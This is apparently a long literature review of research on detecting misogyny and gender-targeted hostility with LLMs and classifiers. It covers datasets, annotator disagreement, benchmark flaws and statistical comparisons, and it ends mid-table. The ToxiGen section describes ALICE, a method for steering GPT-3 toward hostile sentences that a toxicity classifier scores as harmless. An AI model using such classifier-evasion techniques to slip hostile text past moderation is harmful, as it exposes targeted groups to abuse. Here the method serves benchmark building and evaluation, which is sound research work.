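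Repeated answers from one LLM vary less than answers from different people, but that doesn't explain why seven LLMs from three companies gave such similar ratings. The LLMs weren't flagging everything, because they gave both neutral dialogues the lowest rating. The question may have encouraged high ratings by naming microaggressions and describing their harm, whereas an LLM moderating a comment section would usually get a more general question. The study is also little help in explaining why LLMs miss implicit hostility, since these LLMs missed none of it.

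### Labels from the people a post is about

One response to disagreement is to give priority to the judgments of the people a comment targets. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected about 40,000 labels for 6,822 posts about eight groups, including women and LGBTQ+ people. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group, and scores above 3 counted as toxic.

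Group members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. For posts about Asian people, outsiders more often overlooked harm, but for posts about women and LGBTQ+ people, they more often saw harm where group members did not. Majority voting could therefore make a detector too strict as well as too lenient. For example, a system meant to protect women may remove posts that women themselves consider harmless.

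The posts came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated text about minority groups, and GPT-4o wrote surrounding comments for 4,302 of the 6,822 posts. Because the text was machine-generated and all the annotators lived in the United States, the results may not apply to real comments or to other countries. Outsiders had to predict how the group would react, so part of the disagreement may reflect poor predictions rather than different values.

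Suvarna and colleagues treated the group members' ratings as correct and measured how often detectors matched them:

| Detector | Posts about women | Posts about LGBTQ+ people |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 73.8% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 69.7% |
| LlamaCitizen-8B | 85.0% | 71.2% |

LlamaCitizen-8B is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on group members' labels. To test whether the source of the labels mattered, the researchers also fine-tuned versions on outsiders' labels and on majority votes. Across all eight groups, accuracy was 64.3% without fine-tuning, 72.3% with outsiders' labels, 74.9% with majority votes and 75.2% with group members' labels.

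Most of the improvement came from training on labels at all, regardless of who supplied them. The last two versions differed by only about two of the 669 test posts. Training on group members' labels also had an advantage because the test used their labels too. The source of the labels seems to matter, but disagreement between members and outsiders probably accounts for only a small part of the original model's errors.

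### Predicting what a group would say

Collecting labels from every affected group is expensive, so researchers have asked whether an LLM could predict them. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs questions such as what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. They used 120 comments that at least 50 members of each group had rated for themselves.

A single LLM estimate of what women think on average was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. This is possible because each woman knows her own opinion, but that opinion is a poor estimate of the average.

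Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. If one randomly chosen woman answers yes or no, her answer counts as 1 or 0, and its average squared distance from 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. An LLM that always estimates 40% is wrong by 0.2, which gives a squared error of only 0.04. Averaging the answers of *k* women reduces their error to 0.24 ÷ *k*, so it would take six women to match this rather inaccurate LLM. In general, the LLM does better than one person when

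bias² + variance < *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of the group that finds the comment toxic, bias is the LLM's average error, and variance measures how much its estimates fluctuate. The advantage is greatest when a group is evenly divided. It disappears when everyone agrees, because any member can then give the right answer.

People also had trouble predicting others' opinions. They tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, and women were especially inaccurate about men. But people were better than most LLMs at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. In a separate dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, an LLM's errors grew as the groups became more specific. An LLM may therefore be least reliable for the small groups that are hardest to recruit.

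Turning on an LLM's reasoning mode sometimes made its predictions worse. Amin and colleagues found that the LLM would start by estimating what people think of a comment but drift into deciding whether it met a definition of toxicity. An ordinary moderation prompt calls only for that decision. If 45% of women find a comment toxic, a yes-or-no answer can't show that, even if the LLM could have predicted it.

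### Whether hostility to men counts

Some disagreements are about what counts as gender-targeted toxicity rather than what a comment means. One side defines misogyny by its role in a society where men have more power. On this definition, an insult to men isn't equivalent to an insult to women, because it doesn't help keep men subordinate. The other side defines gendered hostility by its content, so contempt for men and contempt for women both count. Someone who accepts the first definition could still object to an insult to men as ordinary abuse.

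*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels both misogyny and misandry, which it defines as hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against men. It contains about 12,700 English and 8,400 Chinese texts from YouTube and earlier datasets. Among the texts labelled sexist, 4,840 in English and 619 in Chinese contain misogyny, while 954 in English and 600 in Chinese contain misandry. The paper describes misandry as a lesser problem than misogyny and mainly a reaction to it.

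Under their rules, mocking a man for being feminine counts as misogyny rather than misandry because it expresses contempt for feminine qualities. In the English test set, 47% of the sexist comments about men were misogynistic and 34% were misandrist. In the Chinese set, 5% were misogynistic and 63% were misandrist. Some of the other rules are debatable. For example, words such as "mansplaining" count as signs of misandry, although a woman might use them to complain about sexism.

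The table shows F1 scores for some of the models Luo and colleagues tested. They trained BERT on the data, and the others are LLMs from 2022 and 2023.

| Model | English misogyny | English misandry | Chinese misogyny | Chinese misandry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ChatGPT | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| ChatGLM | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Baichuan | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
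| Alpaca | 0.85 | 0.17 | – | – |

The models scored much higher on English misogyny than on English misandry, which seems to reflect how common each was in the test comments more than how well the models detected it. Alpaca labelled every English comment as both. It scored 0.85 on misogyny because about three-quarters of the sexist test comments were misogynistic, and only 0.17 on misandry because about 9% were misandrist. ChatGPT did only slightly better on either task. Its errors on misandry were mostly false alarms, and it wrongly found misandry in more than half of the English comments that had none. In Chinese, where misogyny and misandry were about equally common, each model's scores for the two were much closer.

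Luo and colleagues suggest that the LLMs' training data contained little English misandry. That may be true, but the different proportions in the test set could produce much of the gap on their own.

Studies of whole communities face the same dispute over definitions. Coppolillo (2025), in *Women who hate men*, compared Reddit communities classed as misogynistic with others classed as misandrist. Petrova (2026), in a news report also titled *Women who hate men*, describes the two kinds as having similar vocabulary and toxicity scores, which Coppolillo takes as a reason to moderate both in the same way. But one of the supposedly misandrist communities was a mainstream feminist forum, and the analysis kept its posts if they mentioned men. A post about violence by men could therefore raise the forum's toxicity score without expressing hatred of men. *A Holistic Indicator of Polarization to Measure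 Online Sexism* (2024) measured toxicity towards each gender separately. It found the highest levels directed at women, but some communities were hostile to men. One dating forum for women scored high for toxicity towards both genders.

Such comparisons give no basis for choosing between the two definitions, because insults with similar wording may not have similar effects. A platform has to choose a definition before it can measure how well an LLM applies it.

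### Transgender people in the data

Much less of this evidence concerns hostility to transgender people. *ModelCitizens* groups them with other LGBTQ+ people, so its figures combine comments about gender identity with comments about sexual orientation. Annotators agreed least about this group, with an alpha of 0.30, compared with 0.47 for posts about women. Llama-3.1-8B also did worst on posts about this group, matching group members' labels only 53.0% of the time. A detector that called every post about LGBTQ+ people harmless would have been right about 66% of the time if the test set had the same mix of harmful and harmless posts as the full collection.

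Definitions can also hide this hostility. Annotators for *BeyondGender* recorded a transgender person's gender as the commenter saw it. If a commenter insists that a trans woman is a man, the dataset records the target as a man, even though denying her gender may be the point of the insult. Deligianni and colleagues instead class hostility to trans women as misogyny and link it to the belief that gender is fixed at birth. A detector trained under one of these rules could be marked wrong under the other even if it interpreted the comment correctly.

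### Errors on comments that people agree about

Disagreement can't explain every failure, because LLMs also misjudge comments whose labels are not in dispute. The five LLMs that Chen and Wang tested, when asked directly, were wrong more than a third of the time on Chinese comments that both annotators had labeled the same way. In Schouten and colleagues' study, GPT-4o missed toxic implications in Reddit comments where all three annotators had found them.

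*BeyondGender* provides less direct evidence. In a sample of 300 texts, its annotators gave consistent answers at least 93% of the time for every label. Yet ChatGPT missed 20% of mildly worded misogyny in Chinese, compared with 7% of openly hostile misogyny. BERT missed 58% of mild misandry and 20% of hostile misandry. The annotators may have agreed less about mild comments than about the sample as a whole, so some of these misses could involve disputed labels.

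Clearer guidelines can also reduce disagreement, as they did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. But they don't work equally well everywhere. In *GENDIS*, annotators using the same definitions agreed much more in India than in Nigeria.

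## The view that older tests hide the problem

If a test contains few implicit comments, a detector can miss most of them and still get a high score. On this view, the standard benchmarks had this flaw, so detectors scored well for years while missing stereotypes, jokes and coded insults. The view explains why the misreadings attracted so little attention but not why an LLM misreads a comment, so it is compatible with the other explanations.

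This view concerns a benchmark's discriminating power, or how well it separates better detectors from worse ones. If it is right, detectors should score similarly on open abuse and very differently on implicit hostility. Good performance on abuse in general should also be a poor guide to performance on misogyny.

### How researchers collected the older tests

Hateful comments are rare in random samples, so many researchers searched for posts containing offensive words instead. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the hateful tweets in earlier datasets contained profanity. The share was 69.8% in a 2017 dataset of 24,802 tweets, which Davidson and colleagues had collected by searching for terms from a hate speech lexicon, and 73.9% in a set of 80,000 tweets. A detector can do well on such data by recognising swear words, and sexist remarks in ordinary words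 are rarely included.

Jigsaw released comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages for a public contest that began in 2017. Crowd workers had labelled the comments for toxicity and for types such as insult, threat and "identity hate". None of the labels is specific to gender, and a polite claim that women make poor leaders may not count as toxic.

*Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) compared a detector trained to find sexism with a version of Detoxify, a toxicity classifier trained on comments from a later Jigsaw contest. Both classified sentences that 15 GPT models had completed about women, men or people in general. Agreement between the two detectors, measured by kappa, was 0.09 for GPT-2, 0.16 for GPT-3, and about zero for GPT-4 and GPT-5. This suggests that toxicity labels and sexism labels measure different things. But kappa also tends to be low when one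 detector flags almost nothing, and these texts weren't comments by real users.

ElSherief and colleagues built the Latent Hatred dataset to test detection of implicit hate. They chose the three most followed Twitter accounts for each of eight types of US hate group and collected 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017. They kept tweets containing words typical of each ideology, then removed openly offensive ones with a classifier and two lists of offensive terms. Only 3.2% of the hateful tweets in the final dataset contain profanity. None of the eight types is a misogynist movement, although one is anti-LGBT, so Latent Hatred mainly tests detection of implicit racism and religious hatred.

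EDOS, short for Explainable Detection of Online Sexism, is the older test closest to the subject. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, took 10,000 comments from Gab, a social network that welcomes far-right speech, and 10,000 from Reddit communities of incels, pick-up artists and men's rights activists. To avoid relying on slurs, they combined six ways of choosing comments on each site:

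- 1,000 with a sexist keyword.
- 1,000 with a sexist keyword and a word such as "she" or "girl".
- 1,000 spread evenly over the range of Perspective API's toxicity scores.
- 1,000 spread evenly over the scores of their own sexism classifier.
- 1,000 on which Perspective and their classifier strongly disagreed.
- 5,000 chosen by combining words about women with other Perspective scores, such as identity attack.

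Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labeled the EDOS comments using detailed guidelines, and experts settled their disagreements. About 24% of the comments were sexist. EDOS covers only abuse of women, so it can't show how detectors handle hostility to men. The annotators saw each comment without its thread. The comments end in October 2018, so more recent slang is missing.

Still, EDOS also tests for implicit sexism. Two categories that include many implicit comments, "animosity" and "prejudiced discussion", make up 44% of the sexist comments in its test set. The ten best systems in a 2023 contest all misjudged the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments, and 62% of those were sexist comments they missed. One was a backhanded compliment: "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" In an earlier contest on hate against women and immigrants, 89% of the top three systems' errors were false alarms.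 Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to EDOS's more varied sampling.

### How ToxiGen works

Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, avoided searching for implicit hate by having an LLM write it. Their benchmark has 274,186 sentences about 13 groups, including women and LGBTQ+ people, and about half are meant to be toxic. They left out men because they didn't include groups they regarded as historically dominant. They produced the sentences as follows:

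1. They gathered harmless sentences about each group from blogs and news articles, and implicitly toxic ones from hate forums and Reddit.
2. They gave some of these examples to GPT-3, read its responses and added the best ones to the examples. They repeated this until they had 26 sets, one toxic and one harmless for each group.
3. They gave GPT-3 examples from one set so that it would continue with a similar sentence. Each new sentence took the label of its prompt, and 260,012 sentences came from this step.
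4. They produced another 14,174 sentences with a method called ALICE, which uses a toxicity classifier to influence GPT-3's choice of words.

An LLM writes a sentence one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. ALICE keeps the ten most promising partial sentences at each step and ranks possible continuations by

0.5 × log(GPT-3's probability) + 0.5 × log(classifier's probability of the wanted label).

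After a toxic prompt, ALICE is meant to produce a hostile sentence that the classifier, a version of HateBERT, labels harmless. Suppose GPT-3 gives one continuation a probability of 0.20, but the classifier gives the resulting text only a 0.10 probability of being harmless. That continuation scores −1.96. Another continuation, with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90, scores −1.20, so ALICE ranks it higher even though GPT-3 gives it a lower probability. After a harmless prompt, ALICE searches for harmless sentences that the classifier would flag.

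Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 sentences. For 90.5% of the sentences, most raters thought a human had written them. All three raters chose the same label (toxic, ambiguous or harmless) for only 55% of the sentences. Their overall agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.64.

In a smaller check, the researchers generated two sentences from each of 125 prompts, one with ALICE and one without, and compared the raters' judgements with the prompts' labels. The table shows how often the raters agreed with the labels.

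| Prompt | Without ALICE | With ALICE |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Toxic | 67.7% | 40.3% |

The raters therefore judged most of the sentences that ALICE wrote from toxic prompts to be not toxic. Producing text that satisfied the classifier often removed the hostility. A detector that classifies such a sentence as harmless may be right, but it would be marked wrong under the prompt label, so scores against human ratings are more trustworthy than scores against the prompt labels.

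The researchers then fine-tuned two classifiers on ToxiGen and tested them on its human-rated sentences and on three datasets written entirely or mostly by people. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Test | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
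| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

Training on ToxiGen improved the classifiers' scores on every test, so they learned something useful about human writing. But HateBERT scored 0.96 on ToxiGen and remained mediocre on the other tests. Anyone who saw only the ToxiGen score would have concluded that it could detect implicit hate almost perfectly.

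### Scores that bunch and scores that spread

The clearest comparison of discriminating power comes from Cui and colleagues, who tested eight prompted LLMs on their own sentences with neologisms and on ordinary Chinese comments from a 2023 collection of hate speech. The table shows the models' accuracy.

| LLM | 368 ordinary items | 624 neologism items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 70.4% |
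| Qwen3-8B | 92.9% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.8% | 81.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 93.0% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.9% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.8% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8% | 92.9% |

A score on a few hundred items depends partly on which items the researchers happened to choose. The standard error estimates how much the score would vary across new samples of the same size. For an accuracy of *p* on *n* items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*), which is about 1.3 percentage points at 93% on 368 items.

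The gap between the highest and lowest scores on the ordinary items is 1.4 points, or five items. If each LLM had taken a separate test, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.9 points, so the gap is well within what chance could produce. On the neologism items, the gap is 27.6 points and its standard error is about 2.2. GPT-4o scores highest on the ordinary items and Gemini 3 Flash lowest, and the two swap positions on the neologism items.

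These calculations treat the scores as independent, but all eight LLMs judged the same items. A paired test uses this fact. It ignores the items that two LLMs both got right or both got wrong, and asks whether one LLM won significantly more of the others. Suppose one LLM gets five more ordinary items right than another:

- If they differ on 45 items, the better one wins 25 to 20. Two equally good LLMs would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.
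- If they differ on only five items, the better one wins 5 to 0. Equally good LLMs would do this about 6% of the time.

Even the second result, the strongest possible with a gap of five, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The ordinary items therefore can't distinguish these LLMs, whatever the item-by-item results are. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash differ by about 172 on the neologism items, which is too many to be due to chance, however their errors overlap.

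The comparison shows that eight LLMs can look equally good on ordinary hate speech but differ greatly on a harder kind. It doesn't isolate implicitness, because the neologism sentences test unfamiliar vocabulary and aren't all about gender.

Scores on the English tests don't bunch together in the same way. Researchers still use these tests. *When to Invoke* (2026) describes Latent Hatred and ToxiGen as widely used, *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes 940 ToxiGen items in its evaluation, and *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) tests GPT-5.2 and other LLMs on EDOS. If LLMs had reached a ceiling on these tests, their scores should be high and close together.

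LLM scores on Latent Hatred are neither near the maximum nor all close together. *SMARTER* (2025) asked LLMs to sort its tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and neither, with labelled examples in the prompt. GPT-5-chat averaged about 0.60 out of 1, GPT-4.1 0.63 and GPT-4o-mini 0.25. The test clearly separates GPT-4o-mini, the smallest, from the other two, but it can't rank those two because changing the examples in the prompt moved GPT-5-chat's score between 0.54 and 0.65. LLMs released since then may do better.

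LLMs score higher on another older set, HateXplain, but their recall is much better than their precision. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, removed the set's merely "offensive" posts, which should have made the task easier. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 95% of the hateful posts with a precision of 72%, and GPT-4o-mini found 98% with a precision of 62%. Both models had little room to improve recall but plenty of room to reduce false alarms.

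### Why a test stops separating detectors

Label noise limits how high an LLM can score. If about 7% of the labels on Cui and colleagues' ordinary items were wrong, that could explain why the LLMs all scored near 93%. The eight scores vary only about a third as much as they would if the LLMs made their errors independently, so the LLMs probably failed on many of the same items. Those items could be mislabeled or just hard.

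EDOS offers more direct evidence. Its top three systems in 2023 had macro-F1 scores of 0.8746, 0.8740 and 0.8740, a gap of about two comments. Kirk and colleagues inspected 100 of the 162 comments that all ten leading systems had misjudged, and judged 24 to be mislabelled. If that rate holds for all 162, about 39 labels were wrong. A macro-F1 of 0.8746 implies roughly 370 errors, so those 39 would account for only about a tenth of them. Wrong labels may be more common among the comments that nobody inspected, but the inspection doesn't show that the leading systems had reached the highest score the labels allow. *Explaining Matters* (2025) still used 0.8746 as a score for comparison.

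Surface words can also reveal whether a post is toxic, as the high rates of profanity in keyword collections show. A group's name can be a clue too. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a finding that over 93% of the posts mentioning Jewish people in the Social Bias Inference Corpus are toxic. Most of SBIC+, the English collection of implicit misogyny, comes from that corpus. ElSherief and colleagues note that 31% of the corpus's posts are questions leading up to a mean joke, so a detector could learn to flag the joke format without understanding the jokes.

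Removing slurs doesn't fully solve this. On Latent Hatred, a simple model that used only short sequences of words reached an F1 of 0.64, not far below the 0.70 of the best version of BERT. Word frequencies seem less useful on EDOS, where a model using them scored a macro-F1 of 0.49, compared with 0.76 for DistilBERT, a small language model.

Machine-written text like ToxiGen's has patterns that a classifier can learn. Harmless sentences about women in ToxiGen average 64 characters and toxic ones 81. If the lengths roughly follow a bell curve, picking the longer of a harmless and a toxic sentence would identify the toxic one about 63% of the time. HateBERT scores 0.96 on ToxiGen and 0.71 or less on the other tests, which is consistent with it having learned such patterns. However, the other tests also define and sample toxicity differently, so it is unknown how much these patterns raise the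 ToxiGen score.

Using several LLMs as writers makes the text more varied, but it can also make a writer's style a clue to whether a text is hateful. Zhang and colleagues had eight LLMs write 791,283 short monologues about 34 groups. Six models, including four of the writers, then judged 18.7% of Llama-3.1-8B's monologues hateful, compared with 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's. If researchers drew equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from this pool without considering which LLM wrote them, only about 19% of GPT-4o-mini's texts in the sample would be hateful. A detector could then gain accuracy by recognising that model's style. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors may learn such quirks from HateBenchSet, an earlier machine-written benchmark.

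They also found that the safety filter Llama Guard 3 scored an F1 of 85.3% on HateBenchSet and 55.5% on Measuring Hate Speech, a set of human-written comments. The gap may exist because HateBenchSet's machine-written hate is easier to detect, but it may also reflect the researchers' need to convert the human-written set's continuous severity ratings to yes or no. Within HateBenchSet, the filter's F1 was 84.2% on all texts about gender and 73.8% on those about men. ToxiGen and EDOS leave men out, so testing on them can't reveal that weakness.

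The last possibility is that LLMs were trained on the test items. ToxiGen, Latent Hatred and EDOS are all public, so training data collected from the web could include their items and even their labels. For these three sets, this is only a suspicion. A convincing test would compare an LLM's scores on old items with its scores on new items of the same kind and difficulty. GPT-5-chat's modest result on Latent Hatred suggests that it hadn't memorised many of those labels.

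### From general abuse to misogyny in Polish

If tests of general abuse hide weaknesses, a classifier that does well on them should do worse on misogyny. Gajewska (2026) tested this in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* with 867 Facebook comments about a controversy involving Anna Lewandowska, a Polish influencer. The dataset has 446 neutral comments (51.4%), 377 misogynistic ones (43.5%) and 44 that stereotype women without open hostility (5.1%).

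Gajewska fine-tuned two small language models, Polish BERT and HerBERT, on a sample from BAN-PL, a collection of harmful and harmless posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl. She tested them on other BAN-PL posts and on 174 of the Facebook comments. She also fine-tuned both models on Facebook comments, and tested two existing Polish safety classifiers without further training. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

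| Model | Training data | General abuse | Misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | General abuse | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Polish BERT | Misogyny comments | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | General abuse | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT | Misogyny comments | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | Safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard | Safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 |

The two models trained on general abuse lost more than 0.30 when tested on misogyny. With 174 comments, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most four percentage points, so chance can't explain such a large fall. Training on the misogyny comments recovered much of the loss, so the comments weren't impossible to classify. Bielik-Guard also went from well ahead of HerBERT-Guard on general abuse to slightly behind it on misogyny, although the second gap is small enough to be due to chance.

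The two models trained on general abuse also seem to have failed in opposite ways. If the test set had the same proportion of hostile comments as the whole dataset, the published scores imply that Polish BERT missed more than half of the hostile comments, while HerBERT flagged about two-thirds of the neutral ones. Only Polish BERT's errors fit the idea that training on general abuse leaves a model unable to detect misogyny. HerBERT's errors suggest that it could barely distinguish hostile comments from neutral ones.

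The fall also can't be attributed to gender or implicitness alone, because the platform, topic and labelling method changed too. Many of the comments aren't implicit, and Gajewska's example of misogyny calls a woman a whore. Every comment concerns one controversy, so a model trained on them may partly have learned how people talked about Lewandowska.

The labels are another weakness. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.3 each labelled every comment, and an expert decided only the cases where they disagreed, so most of the labels came from the two LLMs. If both mislabelled a comment in the same way, the error went uncorrected. When an expert independently labelled 100 random comments, GPT-5.5's labels matched the expert's for 79% (kappa 0.60) and Grok-4.3's for 73% (kappa 0.53).

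Some labels are open to dispute. Gajewska's example of stereotyping is a comment that a peasant woman can leave the barn, but the barn will never leave her. Her definitions exclude overt hostility from stereotyping, yet this comment is an insult, and it is at least as much about class as about gender.

These labels make higher scores on the dataset hard to interpret. On the three-way task, the best model was HerBERT-Guard fine-tuned on the misogyny comments, with 78.2% accuracy. GPT-5.5 agreed with the expert at close to that rate, so a higher score might only mean that a model had copied the LLMs' labels more closely. HerBERT-Guard's F1 of 0.667 on stereotyping means little because the test set probably had only about nine such comments. Two Polish LLMs, given only a definition, had macro-F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.36.

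The way the dataset was split may also be a problem. The reported training, validation and test sets add up to 1,041 comments, 174 more than the dataset contains. This is harmless if the extra 174 are validation comments counted twice, but if Gajewska used the test comments to choose between versions of a model, the scores after training on misogyny are too high.

### Faults in the newer tests

A harder test isn't necessarily a better one. In collections with only hostile comments, such as ImplicIT-Mis and SBIC+, the worse detector can get the higher score. Consider two detectors facing 1,000 comments, of which 50 are hostile:

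| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hostile comments caught | 80% | 95% |
| Share of harmless comments flagged | 5% | 60% |
| Hostile comments caught | 40 | about 48 |
| Harmless comments flagged | about 48 | 570 |
| Precision | 46% | 8% |

On a test that contains only hostile comments, B scores 15 points higher than A, although a moderator would find B almost useless. Such a test can still provide examples for studying how an LLM explains a comment.

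Adding harmless comments to a test helps only if some of them are hard to tell from hostile ones. *Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (Guo, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2024) combined 2,140 comments from the more implicit EDOS categories with 1,000 randomly chosen non-sexist ones. Mistral, the best of eight LLMs from that period, had an F1 of 0.88, averaged over the two classes in proportion to their size. Calling every comment sexist would have scored about 0.55, more than WizardLM's 0.53.

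Many random comments are easy to recognise as harmless. The harmless comments that are hard to classify resemble those that the leading EDOS systems wrongly flagged: people objecting to sexism, neutral descriptions of anti-feminist groups, and criticism of one woman's actions. A detector that flagged all of these could still score well on a test that uses random comments as its harmless examples.

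Cui and colleagues' neologism test has a similar weakness. Of its 624 sentences, 490 are unsafe, so a detector that always answered "unsafe" would be right 78.5% of the time and beat GPT-4o by 13 points. The published scores imply that GPT-4o judged all 134 safe sentences correctly, and that no LLM wrongly flagged more than about nine. The LLMs' scores therefore differ widely almost entirely because of the unsafe sentences they missed, and the safe sentences were too easy to show which LLMs tend to wrongly flag safe text.

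Labels also become less certain as comments become subtler. Guo and colleagues found that the three original EDOS annotators had disagreed about whether a comment was sexist for 30.5% of the comments that used gendered slurs casually, 61.7% of those about fixed differences between the sexes, and 72.5% of the backhanded compliments. A test made up of backhanded compliments might spread detectors' scores widely, but some of that spread would reflect which annotators' labels each detector's output matched.

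Random samples of real comments avoid artificial contrasts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and several classifiers on representative samples for this reason. However, random samples must be large to include enough relevant comments. At the rate that Koch and colleagues found in India, 1,000 random comments would include about 25 that were negative about gender. If a detector caught 60% of them, the standard error of its recall would be about 10 percentage points, so the sample could distinguish only between detectors with very different recall.

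## Whether stronger models or local training close the gap

Many of the failures described so far come from small or outdated LLMs. One view is that the difficulty is limited to those models and will fade as LLMs become more capable. A competing view is that it will persist until a model is trained on labelled examples from the community in question, because only these show what people there consider hostile.

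If greater capability is enough to close the gap, a leading LLM with a definition in its prompt should do about as well as any model trained on local labels. If local labels are essential, even a small classifier trained on them should beat that LLM, but the classifier should lose its advantage on comments from another country.

### Comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria

*GENDIS* allows the most direct comparison. For each country, Koch and colleagues sampled 1,500 comments containing terms from a local list, 1,500 at random and 200 containing none of the terms. Three annotators from that country labelled each comment without seeing the video or the thread, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

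The researchers tested a general toxicity classifier, four zero-shot LLMs and two small models, XLM-R and SetFit, which they trained on the labelled comments. SetFit learns from pairs of comments, moving the embeddings of comments with the same label closer together and those with different labels apart. It then fits a simple classifier to the adjusted embeddings. To test the two trained models, they split the comments into five parts and scored each part with a version trained on the other four.

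The table shows F1 scores for the stance of gender-related comments. The last two columns are macro-F1.

| Detector | Negative | Neutral | Positive | All comments | Random comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
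| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| XLM-R, trained | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SetFit, trained | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The results support both claims. GPT-5.4 did far better than the two small open LLMs, but SetFit, which can run locally, beat it by three points. SetFit's lead grew to eleven points on random comments, which are closer to what a moderator sees.

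That lead doesn't come from hostile comments. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the negative class, but only one point above SetFit, which is too little to separate them. Llama's 0.70 on that class is only 0.07 above what a detector would score by labeling every gender-related comment negative. GPT-5.4's score on neutral comments was more than double Llama's, so much of the stronger model's gain came from classifying harmless remarks correctly. When the detectors also had to identify whether a comment referred to gender at all, GPT-5.4 scored 0.64 and SetFit 0.63.

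About two-thirds of the random gender-related comments are neutral, so an LLM that mistakes plain descriptions for judgements will do worse on them. This may explain why GPT-5.4 fell to 0.53, but the published scores for random comments don't separate the three classes.

SetFit's advantage disappeared when it had no local labels. When Koch and colleagues trained it on two countries and tested it on the third, its macro-F1 on stance was only 0.47. Versions trained within a single country reached 0.70, even though they learned from about 2,560 comments instead of 6,400. For a country without labelled comments, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 nano would therefore both be much better choices than SetFit.

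The fall to 0.47 is weaker evidence than it looks that hostility about gender is local, because the countries also differ in language and in their mix of labels. Negative comments outnumber neutral ones three to one in Nigeria, while neutral comments are more common in Kenya. Either difference could make a small classifier fail, even if people in both countries found the same things hostile.

SetFit was also trained on labels from the same annotators whose labels it had to predict, while GPT-5.4 received none of their labels. The annotators' guidelines class "King behavior!" as positive and "He's the man of the house" as negative, and a reasonable person could disagree with both. Some of SetFit's lead may therefore come from learning the annotators' habits, and a few examples in the prompt might have given GPT-5.4 the same information.

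The scores also combine explicit and implicit hostility, so even with a tie on the negative class, GPT-5.4 could be better at implicit comments and worse at explicit ones, or the reverse.

### A newer model on Arabic comments

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) tested a newer LLM, GPT-5.6 Terra, and examined which comments it got wrong. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled them as sexist towards women or not. The researchers fine-tuned two small Arabic language models, AraBERT and MARBERT, on about 4,600 of the comments, and prompted GPT-5.6 Terra with the annotators' definition of sexism and 24 labelled examples.

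GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799 on the 1,347 test comments, compared with 0.771 for AraBERT. Its lead was largest in Moroccan Arabic, at six points, and near zero in Egyptian Arabic. The overall difference was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers combined each model's repeated runs into a single decision per comment.

GPT-5.6 Terra and the trained models had similar scores but made opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators considered sexist, while the trained models flagged 78% to 80%. But it flagged around a fifth of the comments that no annotator considered sexist, compared with 12% to 14% for the trained models. One researcher sorted the errors by hand. The table shows the most common kinds among the 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised and the 73 sexist comments that only the trained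 models missed.

| False alarms by GPT-5.6 Terra | Number | Misses by the trained models | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
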